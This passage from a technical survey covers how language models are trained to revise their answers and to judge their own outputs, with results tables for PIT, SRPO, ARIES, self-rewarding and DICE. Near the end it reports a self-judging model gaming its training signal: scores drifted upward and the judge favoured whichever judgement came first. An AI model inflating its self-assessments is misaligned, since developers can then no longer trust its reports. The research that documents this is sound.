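Practice at revising improved the first attempt more than standard training did, but the agent's gain from revision fell from 8.6 and 6.9 points before RefineRL training to 5.6 and 6.2 after it. Part of the improvement in the first attempt may come from more thinking, since the average response grew from about 10,300 tokens to 17,600. RefineRL also trained on nearly twice as many prompts as the standard version. An 8-billion-weight model gained less, about 2.4 points on a single attempt.

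Constant re-checking rarely broke correct programs. On version 6, a round of re-checking turned a correct program into a wrong one 0.5% of the time, and the whole process lost a correct solution on 2.3% of problems. The agent also scored 67.8%, compared with 64.7% for sampling up to 16 new programs until one passed the public tests.

Mathematics is a better test of intrinsic self-correction because the agent has no programs to run and can only prompt the model to re-check its work. An older model, Qwen3-4B, trained only on code, scored 65.2% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 72.9% with the agent. The comparison didn't include an untrained model with the same agent, so the gain may come more from the repeated attempts than from the training.

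### Reasoning Cache: continuing from a summary

Giving a model its full draft to revise fills the prompt and can lead it to repeat the draft's mistakes. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the draft with a summary. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, summarises its strategy and conclusions in a paragraph or two, and discards the rest. It then attempts the problem again, seeing only the question and the summary, and repeats the cycle. It usually starts a new attempt by checking the summary's claims, but sometimes tries another approach.

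In training, the model goes through three cycles on each problem. The researchers pick two of the resulting summaries, have the model write eight solutions from each, and reward the correct ones. They also store summaries and start later training from them, so the model can practise the late stages of a long attempt without generating the earlier stages each time. They do not reward the summaries themselves. When they tried this, results got worse, probably because a good summary received no reward if the problem was still too hard.

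The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. HMMT is a mathematics competition, IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems, and FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology. Methods with several rounds used up to 192,000 tokens per problem on the first two tests and 256,000 on the others.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
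| Original, one answer | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Original, with summaries | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Trained to revise full drafts | 60.4 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 33.5 |
| Trained to continue from summaries | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one long answer | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |

Summaries helped even without training, and training added 4.6 to 15.5 points. The advantage over full drafts was large in mathematics but under a point in science. The method did not always beat a single long answer, since the specialised reasoning model in the last row did better on AIME.

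Extra computation alone does not explain the gains. On IMO-AnswerBench, one long run with summaries scored higher than a vote over 16 separate answers with the same total budget. Wu and colleagues also tested problems that the original model had failed in all 256 independent attempts. With 16 runs per problem, the trained model solved nearly 35% of them at least once, compared with 20% for the original model using the same loop. Wu and colleagues expect less benefit on problems that require a long search through many cases, because a short summary would leave out some of what the model has already ruled out.

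This training rewards each attempt only for its own answer, so it gives no credit for exploration that helps later. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives every round in a chain the same reward, based on whether the final answer is right and how few rounds it took. The model also controls when it summarises. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 21%, which was 9% more than ordinary training on long answers achieved.

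### Do separate rounds still help reasoning models?

Reasoning models already reconsider their work within a single answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of them did after first reaching a candidate answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checks used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The study did not count corrections that a model made before its first candidate answer, so it does not show that self-checking is useless.

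Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on solutions that stopped at either the first or the sixth candidate answer. Models trained on the longer solutions were about 4 points more accurate, almost entirely because their first candidate answers were better. Later corrections added only 0.3 points.

In *ThinkTwice*, Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) alternate between training a model to solve problems and training it to revise one of its own solutions. Both steps give the same reward for a correct answer, with no bonus for repairing a wrong one. They measured how often at least one of four solutions was right, averaged over five mathematics tests. For Qwen3-4B, one revision raised this from 56.0% to 64.1% before training, from 62.2% to 67.4% after standard reinforcement learning, and from 65.6% to 71.9% after ThinkTwice. Revision therefore still added 6.3 points after ThinkTwice, compared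 with 8.1 for the untrained model. ThinkTwice took only 3% longer than standard reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, and late in training the model almost never changed a right solution to a practice problem into a wrong one.

A model that answers well the first time has fewer errors to correct. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers once, without training them to do so. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 correct ones to wrong, although a token limit had cut short many of its solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a weaker reasoning model, corrected 130 and made 44 wrong. A separate revision round is therefore most justified on problems that the model often fails, and when it adds test results or allows more reasoning than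 fits in one answer. The evidence for trained revision in 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the benefit for the largest models remains uncertain.

Some developers now train models to correct themselves within a single answer. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that is highest when the model fixes a wrong answer and lowest when it spoils a right one. A failed attempt to fix a wrong answer scores higher than a needless revision of a right one. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) first trains a model to revise its answers, which makes them extremely long, and then to produce the improved answer directly.

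## Can preference data show a model what "better" means without a written rubric?

No answer key or test can show whether a revision improved an email or a summary. Two versions may both be correct, so the developer must either tell the model what makes one better or let it learn this from people's choices.

### What a short instruction leaves out

When Wang and colleagues asked a model to make its answers more helpful, it mostly added detail, which made the answers longer and sometimes took them off topic. More specific instructions, such as to be polite, give the necessary information and stay on topic, worked better. Vague prompts also make models worse at judging answers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rafailov and colleagues in which a model judged pairs of summaries. It disagreed with people much more often when asked only which summary was better than when asked which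 one covered the most important points without unimportant details.

Length is a poor standard for judging which answer is better. *PReMISE* (2026) points out that many pairs of answers may differ in length even though the longer one is preferred only about half the time.

Wang and colleagues doubt that writing a fuller rubric is practical for complex goals, because people find it hard to think of every criterion in advance, and in fields such as medicine only experts could list them. PIT, the method they propose, uses preference pairs instead. Each pair contains a worse answer and a better one, so it is an example of improvement.

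Later evidence supports the idea that written criteria miss part of what people prefer. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven creative fields. On texts written by people, models trained on the judgements matched human preferences more closely than written rubrics did, and often contradicted the criteria. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that preference training helped most on tasks where it is easier to tell good answers from bad ones than to list what makes them good.

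### How PIT learns to revise

PIT trains a separate model, the reviser, to improve drafts. The drafting model and the reviser start from the same pretrained model, but the first goes through ordinary RLHF and the second through a modified form of it. Wang and colleagues split the preference pairs into three equal parts, one for each stage of training.

| Stage | Ordinary RLHF | PIT |
|---|---|---|
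| Supervised fine-tuning | The model sees the request and learns to write the better answer | The model sees the request and the worse answer, and learns to write the better one |
| Reward model | Scores one answer | Scores how much one answer improves on another |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards good answers | Rewards improvements on a given draft |

For a request $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, the fine-tuning stage minimises

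$$-\log \pi(y_w \mid x, y_l)$$

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the model less likely to produce bad revisions, such as turning the better answer into the worse one, but the model performed worse.

The reward model gives a score $r_{\text{gap}}(x, y_1, y_2)$ for how much better $y_1$ is than $y_2$. Wang and colleagues trained it directly on this difference, although it would be simpler to score both answers with an ordinary reward model and subtract. They did so because earlier work had found that ordinary scores become unreliable among good answers, and that a model trained directly on the difference is less noisy.

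Preference pairs don't record how large the gap is, only which answer won. PIT therefore trains the reward model to put four comparisons in the right order. Let $g_{wl}$ be the gap score when the new answer is $y_w$ and the draft is $y_l$, and name the other three combinations in the same way. The order is then

$$g_{wl} \ge g_{ww} \approx g_{ll} \ge g_{lw}$$

Replacing the worse answer with the better one should score highest, changing nothing should score in the middle, and replacing the better answer with the worse one should score lowest. The loss for one pair is

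$$-\big[\log\sigma(g_{wl}-g_{ww})+\log\sigma(g_{wl}-g_{ll})+\log\sigma(g_{wl}-g_{lw})+\log\sigma(g_{ww}-g_{lw})+\log\sigma(g_{ll}-g_{lw})\big]$$

Suppose the worse answer is the curt email "Send me the data ASAP" and the better one is a polite request to Ashley. The table gives invented scores from two reward models, one that compares the new email with the draft and one that scores only the new email.

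| Change | Compares both emails | Ignores the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Curt to polite ($g_{wl}$) | 2 | 2 |
| Polite to polite ($g_{ww}$) | 0 | 2 |
| Curt to curt ($g_{ll}$) | 0 | −2 |
| Polite to curt ($g_{lw}$) | −2 | −2 |
| Loss | 0.53 | 1.44 |

For the model that compares both emails, the five differences in the loss are 2, 2, 4, 2 and 2. For the model that ignores the draft, they are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 0. Each zero adds about 0.69 to the loss, so this model's loss can't fall below about 1.39, however large its scores are.

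An early version of the loss used only $g_{wl}$ and $g_{lw}$, and the reward model learned to ignore the draft. In the example, the difference between those two scores is 4 in both columns, which shows how this could happen. Adding the comparisons between identical answers fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues also tried training the model to output fixed scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, but its accuracy on 500 test examples fell by about 5%.

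In the reinforcement learning stage, the reviser receives a draft $y_{\text{ref}}$ and writes a new version $y$. Training maximises

$$r_{\text{gap}}(x,y,y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x, y_{\text{ref}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x, y_{\text{ref}})}$$

With the scores in the middle column, the polite email earns 2 points if the draft was curt and none if the draft was already that email. An ordinary reward model would give it the same score both times. In practice, PIT's reward model gave negative scores to identical answers in the synthetic dataset, which discouraged the reviser from copying the draft.

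In this stage, the reviser first trains on both the better and worse answers from the preference dataset, and then on drafts from the drafting model, which are the kind it will receive in use.

### Results from GPT-4, a reward model and people

Wang and colleagues built PIT on PaLM 2 Bison, a mid-sized Google model, and trained it on three datasets. They used the conversations in HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) that people had judged for helpfulness. The second dataset, OpenAI/Summary (2020), contains Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. A larger PaLM 2 model wrote the third, a synthetic set of about 13,000 examples in which one answer met every requirement and the other missed some. In one example, the request was for a serious tagline for a roller-coaster company, with fixed opening words and part of the answer in HTML, and the worse answer left out the HTML.

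The experiments compared PIT with Self-Refine, in which the drafting model criticised and rewrote its own answers. For each comparison, GPT-4 judged 128 examples, and a small reward model based on DeBERTa, a language model with 304 million weights, judged 1,000. People also compared the two methods on the HH-RLHF dataset, where GPT-4 and the reward model disagreed. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

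| Dataset and comparison | GPT-4 | DeBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, PIT against draft | +28.1 | +14.0 | – |
| HH-RLHF, Self-Refine against draft | +43.8 | +8.9 | – |
| HH-RLHF, PIT against Self-Refine | −3.9 | +3.7 | +23.5 |
| OpenAI/Summary, PIT against draft | +20.3 | +7.2 | – |
| Synthetic, PIT against draft | +33.6 | – | – |
| Synthetic, Self-Refine against draft | +16.4 | – | – |
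| Synthetic, PIT against Self-Refine | +10.2 | – | – |

PIT improved the drafts on all three datasets, but whether it beats Self-Refine on HH-RLHF depends on the judge. The automatic results were nearly tied. Self-Refine led by five examples out of 128 with GPT-4 as the judge, and PIT led by 37 out of 1,000 with DeBERTa. The human evaluation favored PIT much more clearly, with 80 wins to Self-Refine's 40 and 50 ties. Five people judged the 170 examples, with two people on each, and a version won only if both chose it.

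Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GPT-4's preference for long, detailed answers, which Self-Refine tends to write. GPT-4 showed this preference despite an instruction to ignore length. For example, when a user asked where the name "Black Friday" came from, Self-Refine's answer mentioned traffic jams in Philadelphia, then described the stress of shopping and the risk of overspending. PIT gave two short explanations, one about shops moving from losses (red ink) to profits (black ink) and one about chaotic crowds. GPT-4 chose Self-Refine's answer and the human judges chose PIT's, although PIT had dropped the draft's information that police in Philadelphia used the term.

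The DeBERTa model may have had the opposite bias, because it was trained on the same preference data as PIT. Neither automatic judge was very reliable on HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 matched the human labels 71% of the time and DeBERTa 69%. PIT's own reward model matched them 66% of the time on a smaller sample, no better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. It did better than the ordinary model on the summaries (73% against 69%) and the synthetic data (96% against 88%).

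Temperature also affected the comparison. The results in the table use a temperature of 1. On HH-RLHF, PIT did best at about 0.4 to 0.6. Self-Refine did best at 0.6 to 0.8, because at low temperatures it tended to keep the whole draft and add details at the end. With each method at its best temperature, PIT led Self-Refine by 9.2 points in the DeBERTa evaluation.

### Easy drafts before hard ones

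Wang and colleagues tested whether PIT needs both parts of its reinforcement learning, one using dataset answers and the other using the drafting model's answers. On HH-RLHF, with DeBERTa as the judge, a reviser trained with only the first part beat the original drafts by 4.4 points, and one trained with only the second beat them by 0.2. A reviser trained with both beat them by 14.0.

Both failures happened because the drafts were much better than the answers in the dataset. GPT-4 preferred the draft in 72% of cases and the dataset's better answer in 17%. A reviser trained only on dataset answers never learned to improve text this good, and one that started on the drafts found few improvements to learn from.

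The reviser can also take its own output as the next draft. The next table gives Elo scores over five rounds, again with DeBERTa as the judge. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Method and dataset | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT, HH-RLHF | 921 | 1033 | 1016 | 1018 | 1036 | 1025 |
| Self-Refine, HH-RLHF | 921 | 1001 | 982 | 995 | 990 | 982 |
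| PIT, OpenAI/Summary | 900 | 1022 | 1049 | 1031 | 985 | 1013 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The differences between later rounds were small, and the ranking of the PIT rounds on HH-RLHF changed when Wang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons before calculating the scores. They suggest stopping when the reviser returns the same text twice, which sometimes happened at low temperatures.

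### What the PIT experiments leave open

PIT's lead over Self-Refine is weak evidence against detailed rubrics, because Self-Refine was not given one. On HH-RLHF, its prompts asked for an answer that was more helpful, met the user's needs and stayed on topic. They contained none of the worked examples that Madaan and colleagues had used to show good feedback. Wang and colleagues left Self-Refine out of the summary tests because they considered it unsuitable for a dataset with only one kind of instruction. On the synthetic data, a rubric would have been easy to write, since each request listed its own requirements. PIT's lead there may come more from training on similar examples than from learning unstated preferences.

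Training on preferences did not stop PIT from padding answers either. When one user asked how many terms a mayor can serve, PIT expanded a draft of about 60 words to about 200, mentioning the regular turnover of leadership three times and wishing the user luck with their research. It may have learned to add good wishes from the preference pairs, along with more useful behavior. Because PIT has no written rubric from which a developer could delete a bad rule, removing such behavior requires different pairs or more training.

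Preference pairs also go out of date. PIT's reward model was trained on answers that were mostly worse than the drafts it later had to compare, so it had to extrapolate. Better drafting models would widen this gap in quality unless people compared newer answers. All the experiments used PaLM 2, with at most 512 tokens each for the request, the draft and the revision, so they provide little evidence about long documents or current models. PIT also takes a lot of compute, because the reviser in these tests was as large as the drafting model and each needed its own training.

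### One model that answers and revises

Later methods removed the need for a second model. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) introduced SRPO, which trains a single model both to answer requests and to revise answers. SRPO learns directly from preference pairs without a reward model.

Let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers a new answer $y'$ to a draft $y$. Choi and colleagues looked for the reviser that best balances winning such comparisons against staying close to the starting model, and derived that it satisfies

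$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid y,x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y' \mid y,x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y \mid y,x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid y,x)}\right]$$

The bracket measures how much training has increased the model's tendency to write the new answer rather than repeat the draft. It is zero if people like both equally. If 90% of people prefer the new answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bracket should equal 4, which makes the odds of writing the new answer rather than repeating the draft about 55 times what they were before training. The model learns both to replace a worse draft with the better answer and to keep a better draft instead of replacing it with the worse one.

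Choi and colleagues used SRPO to train LLaMA-7B on 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. On news articles, which were not in the preference data, the SRPO model won 90% of comparisons after five revisions, 15 percentage points more than a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The advantage was smaller on Reddit posts. Revision did not improve the DPO model's summaries. In an example about caffeine supplements, the DPO model returned its first summary unchanged, while the SRPO model added the product's name and monthly cost.

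The comparison favours SRPO, because only SRPO was trained with an earlier summary in its prompt. The tests also relied on GPT-4 alone, so they may share the bias towards detail that affected the PIT results.

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) combined a similar revision loss with DPO in *ARIES*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 preference pairs, then had it answer new prompts and revise each answer three times. They used these answers to make new preference pairs for two more rounds of training. In one version, they always treated the first answer as worse and the last as better. In another, a reward model picked the best and worst of the four answers.

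The table shows win rates against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions and uses a GPT-4-based judge. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Training | Length-controlled, first answer | After three revisions | Raw, first answer | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.9 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
| ARIES, before the extra rounds | 19.1 | 28.8 | 18.6 | 27.1 |
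| ARIES, two extra rounds, no reward model | 28.4 | 41.3 | 29.7 | 39.5 |
| Repeated DPO with a reward model | 34.1 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 27.8 |
| ARIES, two extra rounds with a reward model | 45.0 | 62.3 | 46.8 | 63.3 |

Before the extra rounds, DPO and ARIES gave first answers of similar quality, but only ARIES improved them much by revising. The gains remain after correcting for length, which weakens part of the objection to GPT-4's judgements of PIT. They were much smaller in mathematics, where three revisions raised the best version's accuracy from 71.9% to 73.6% on GSM8K and from 48.7% to 50.1% on MATH.

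However, GPT-4 labelled the preference data, which came from UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4-based judge scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to revise towards a standard in preference data, but not that human readers would like the revisions as much. The table also compares four successive answers with a single answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

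### When to leave a draft alone

A reviser trained only to turn worse answers into better ones may change a draft that was already good. In *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a reviser on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt. The reviser learned to turn lower-ranked answers into the top-ranked one. It usually improved weak answers but sometimes made strong ones worse.

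Chen and colleagues then had this first reviser rewrite more answers, and used a reward model to measure how much each improved. They labeled large improvements "major revise", most smaller ones "minor revise", and most answers that barely improved or got worse "no revise". They trained the final reviser to choose a label before writing. Reward models scored 55.7% of its changes to top-ranked answers as improvements, a much higher share than for revisers without this training. Its caution also left some of the weakest answers unchanged, and it did slightly worse on that group than other revisers did.

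The revised answers can also serve as training data for another model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on revisions of its own answers and then on revised answers from the much larger Qwen1.5-32B. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, rose from 6.33 to 7.32. Fine-tuning only on revisions of its own answers raised the score to 6.89, slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback (6.99). Much of the improvement therefore depended on the larger model, which was also the base for the reviser.

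Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, took a simpler approach that uses only supervised fine-tuning. They trained a reviser first to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them, which worked better than training on corrections alone. The reviser doesn't need the drafting model's weights, so one small reviser can revise answers from many models, including commercial ones. Ji and colleagues tested it with 11 models.

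The main version of Aligner relied on written principles, which GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators followed when they corrected its training answers. But Ji and colleagues also trained versions on ordinary preference pairs. With pairs from HH-RLHF, Alpaca-7B plus Aligner outperformed Alpaca-7B trained with RLHF by 9.6% on helpfulness and 3.4% on harmlessness.

A small trained reviser can improve on prompting most when the drafting model is a poor critic of its own work. The main version of Aligner improved the helpfulness of Alpaca2-7B's answers by 36.6%, compared with 30.1% when the model criticised and revised them itself. For GPT-4, self-criticism improved helpfulness more, by 26.6% against 17.5%, although Aligner improved harmlessness more. *Stream Aligner* (2025) extends the method by correcting each sentence before the drafting model writes the next.

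### Bringing written criteria back

A reviser trained only on pairs gives no reasons for its changes, so it is hard to tell what standard it applies. Wang and colleagues tried having PIT write a reflection before each revision, but the revisions got worse in a small test on the synthetic data. They suspect that the reflections in the training data were poor.

Other researchers trained models to write critiques. The method in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique when a judge prefers the revised answer to the original. The judge that compared answers most accurately did not produce the best critic, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose a judge. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 annotators helped write feedback on answers and edit the answers to match. The researchers used this data to train one model to give feedback and another to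 make the edits. Collecting such data takes far more human work than choosing between two answers, but it records the reasons that preference pairs leave out.

Developers can also extract a rubric from the pairs. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a method that proposes criteria to explain individual choices, checks them against the pairs and condenses them into a short list that people can read and edit. PReMISE discards criteria that distinguish between answers but don't reliably favour the one people chose. For example, it would discard length if people chose the longer answer only half the time. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter model to generate rubrics for writing tasks, and the writing model revises its drafts up to four times to meet them. These methods weaken the original case for PIT, which assumed that people would have to write every criterion.

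A rubric can also change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that compares answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model, and adds criteria for errors or good qualities that the existing rubric misses. This raised scores by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. The system addresses outdated standards, but it still depends on putting preferences into words. Spangher and colleagues found that doing so shifts the preferences themselves, away from what people find hard to express.

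## What happens when the model judges its own answers during training?

Preference training requires a judgement about which of two answers is better. In most of the methods described so far, a person, GPT-4 or a separate reward model made that judgement. The model being trained can also judge its own answers, which removes most of the labelling but also the outside check. Most such methods train on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

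### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF trades a high reward against staying close to the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They began with the known solution to this trade-off. For a reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

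This model takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of answers with high rewards. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which contains only the probabilities from the two models:

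$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets acts as a reward. A model trained with DPO therefore contains an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

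The table works this out for a polite and a curt email to Ashley, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Email | Starting model | After some training | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite (preferred) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Curt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | −0.23 |

The gap of 0.53 corresponds to a 63% chance that a person prefers the polite email. The loss has fallen to 0.46 from 0.69, its value when the two models are identical. The curt email is still five times as probable as the polite one, but the polite one already has the higher implicit reward. So a model can rank two answers correctly before it reliably writes the better one.

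DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The weight is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, which was 0.5 for this pair at the start and is now 0.37. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's output could degenerate.

### One round of self-rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B both to write answers and to score them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of judging. They made the judging examples by having a model score answers that people had already ranked, then keeping the scores that agreed with the human ranking.

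The self-rewarding loop then began with a fixed model, Llama 2 Chat 70B, writing new requests after seeing eight examples. The model in training wrote four answers to each request at a temperature of 0.7.

The same model then scored its answers out of 5. The prompt told it to award one point if the answer was relevant, another if it covered much of the question, and a third if it was useful. A fourth point was for a clear, well-organised answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The model wrote a short justification before each score. Because scores vary between attempts, it judged each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

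Suppose the four drafts of the email to Ashley have average scores of 4.3, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.7. The highest- and lowest-scoring drafts become a preference pair, and the other two are not used. If all four had tied, the request would have produced no pair. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs for DPO, and the model trained on them produced 6,942 for the next round.

This loop still relies on a written rubric, although a short and general one, and the rubric's wording affects how closely the model's judgments match people's. A model trained without examples of judging ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people had when given the point-by-point prompt, but only 26.6% when given a prompt that described five levels of quality.

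### Better answers, longer answers

Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as the first of their three iterations, so the model judged its own answers in only two of them.

| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
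| Agreement with human rankings (% of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers. The win rates are not corrected for the judge's bias towards length, so they probably overstate the improvement. A small human evaluation also found an improvement. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and the later models had a larger lead over a model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers.

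The model also became a slightly better judge, although the loop gave it no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following, so it improves as the model gets better at following instructions. But most of the improvement came from the judging examples based on human rankings, which raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds added 3 points. The share of the model's top-scored answers that people also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

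The model did not improve at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the seed requests, few of which involve reasoning, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) adapts the loop to mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

Yuan and colleagues found that the model needed to train on its lower-scoring answers as well as its high-scoring ones. Adding only the high-scoring answers to the training data did not improve performance. Training on only the best answers can work when they are selected by majority vote or an answer key, perhaps because these methods separate good answers from bad ones more sharply than a score out of 5 does.

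### Training the judge as well

If a model's answers improve faster than its ability to judge them, it will eventually be unable to tell which are better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the same model a third role as a meta-judge, which compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the one that applied the rubric more accurately.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 5,000 requests per round. The model wrote seven answers to each request and judged each answer eleven times. For judge training, the researchers chose the answer whose scores varied most, since its judgements were the least certain. The meta-judge compared these judgements in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and the best and worst judgements became a preference pair for DPO.

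The researchers also corrected for length when they selected answers. Suppose the best answer to a request scored 4.6 and the worst 3.6. With their setting of 0.4, every answer that scored at least 4.2 counted as equally good, and the shortest of these became the winner. The loser was the longest answer in a similar band at the bottom of the range.

The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both methods used the length correction and started from a model that had a 25.5% win rate after fine-tuning on judging examples.

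| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, so these results are better evidence of real improvement than the 2024 results for Llama 2. Training the judge seems to have helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Meta-rewarding and self-rewarding were less than a point apart after the third round, and almost all of meta-rewarding's final lead appeared in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

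The model improved little as a judge. On 170 pairs of answers, the original model agreed with GPT-4's judgments 56.0% of the time. After four rounds of training, agreement was 57.4% with meta-rewarding and 53.0% without it. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

Training also made the scores drift upwards. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge initially chose the higher one 63% of the time. After one round of training it did so 98% of the time. Because training rewarded generous judgements, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, even though it was scoring answers from the same original model each time. The meta-judge also became more likely to choose whichever judgement came first. When two judgements gave the same score, it picked the first 48% of the time before this training and 88% afterwards.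 The researchers stopped training the judge after the first two rounds and then trained the model only to answer.

### DICE: scoring with the implicit reward

Good answers often tie when they are scored out of 5. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drops the judging prompt. Its method, DICE, starts with a model already trained with DPO and scores the model's new answers with the implicit reward, which requires only the probabilities that the model and its previous version give to each answer.

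In each round, the model writes 16 answers to each request. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. The updated model then supplies the implicit reward for the next round.

Used directly, the implicit reward strongly favoured length. Winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character:

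$$\hat r_{\text{length}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{previous}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer. DICE searches for an $\alpha$ that gives winning and losing answers nearly the same average length, which reduced the difference to 21 characters. It also mixes in pairs from the original preference data, so that the model does not learn only from its own judgments. A half-and-half mixture worked best for Zephyr-7B, one of the two models tested.

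| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary DPO | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| More DPO on the old pairs, two rounds | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Judging prompt, two rounds | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DICE, one round | 19.0 | 25.1 |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Llama 3's score also rose on Arena-Hard, from 22.3% to 39.1%. This matters because the researchers had tuned some of their settings on AlpacaEval 2.

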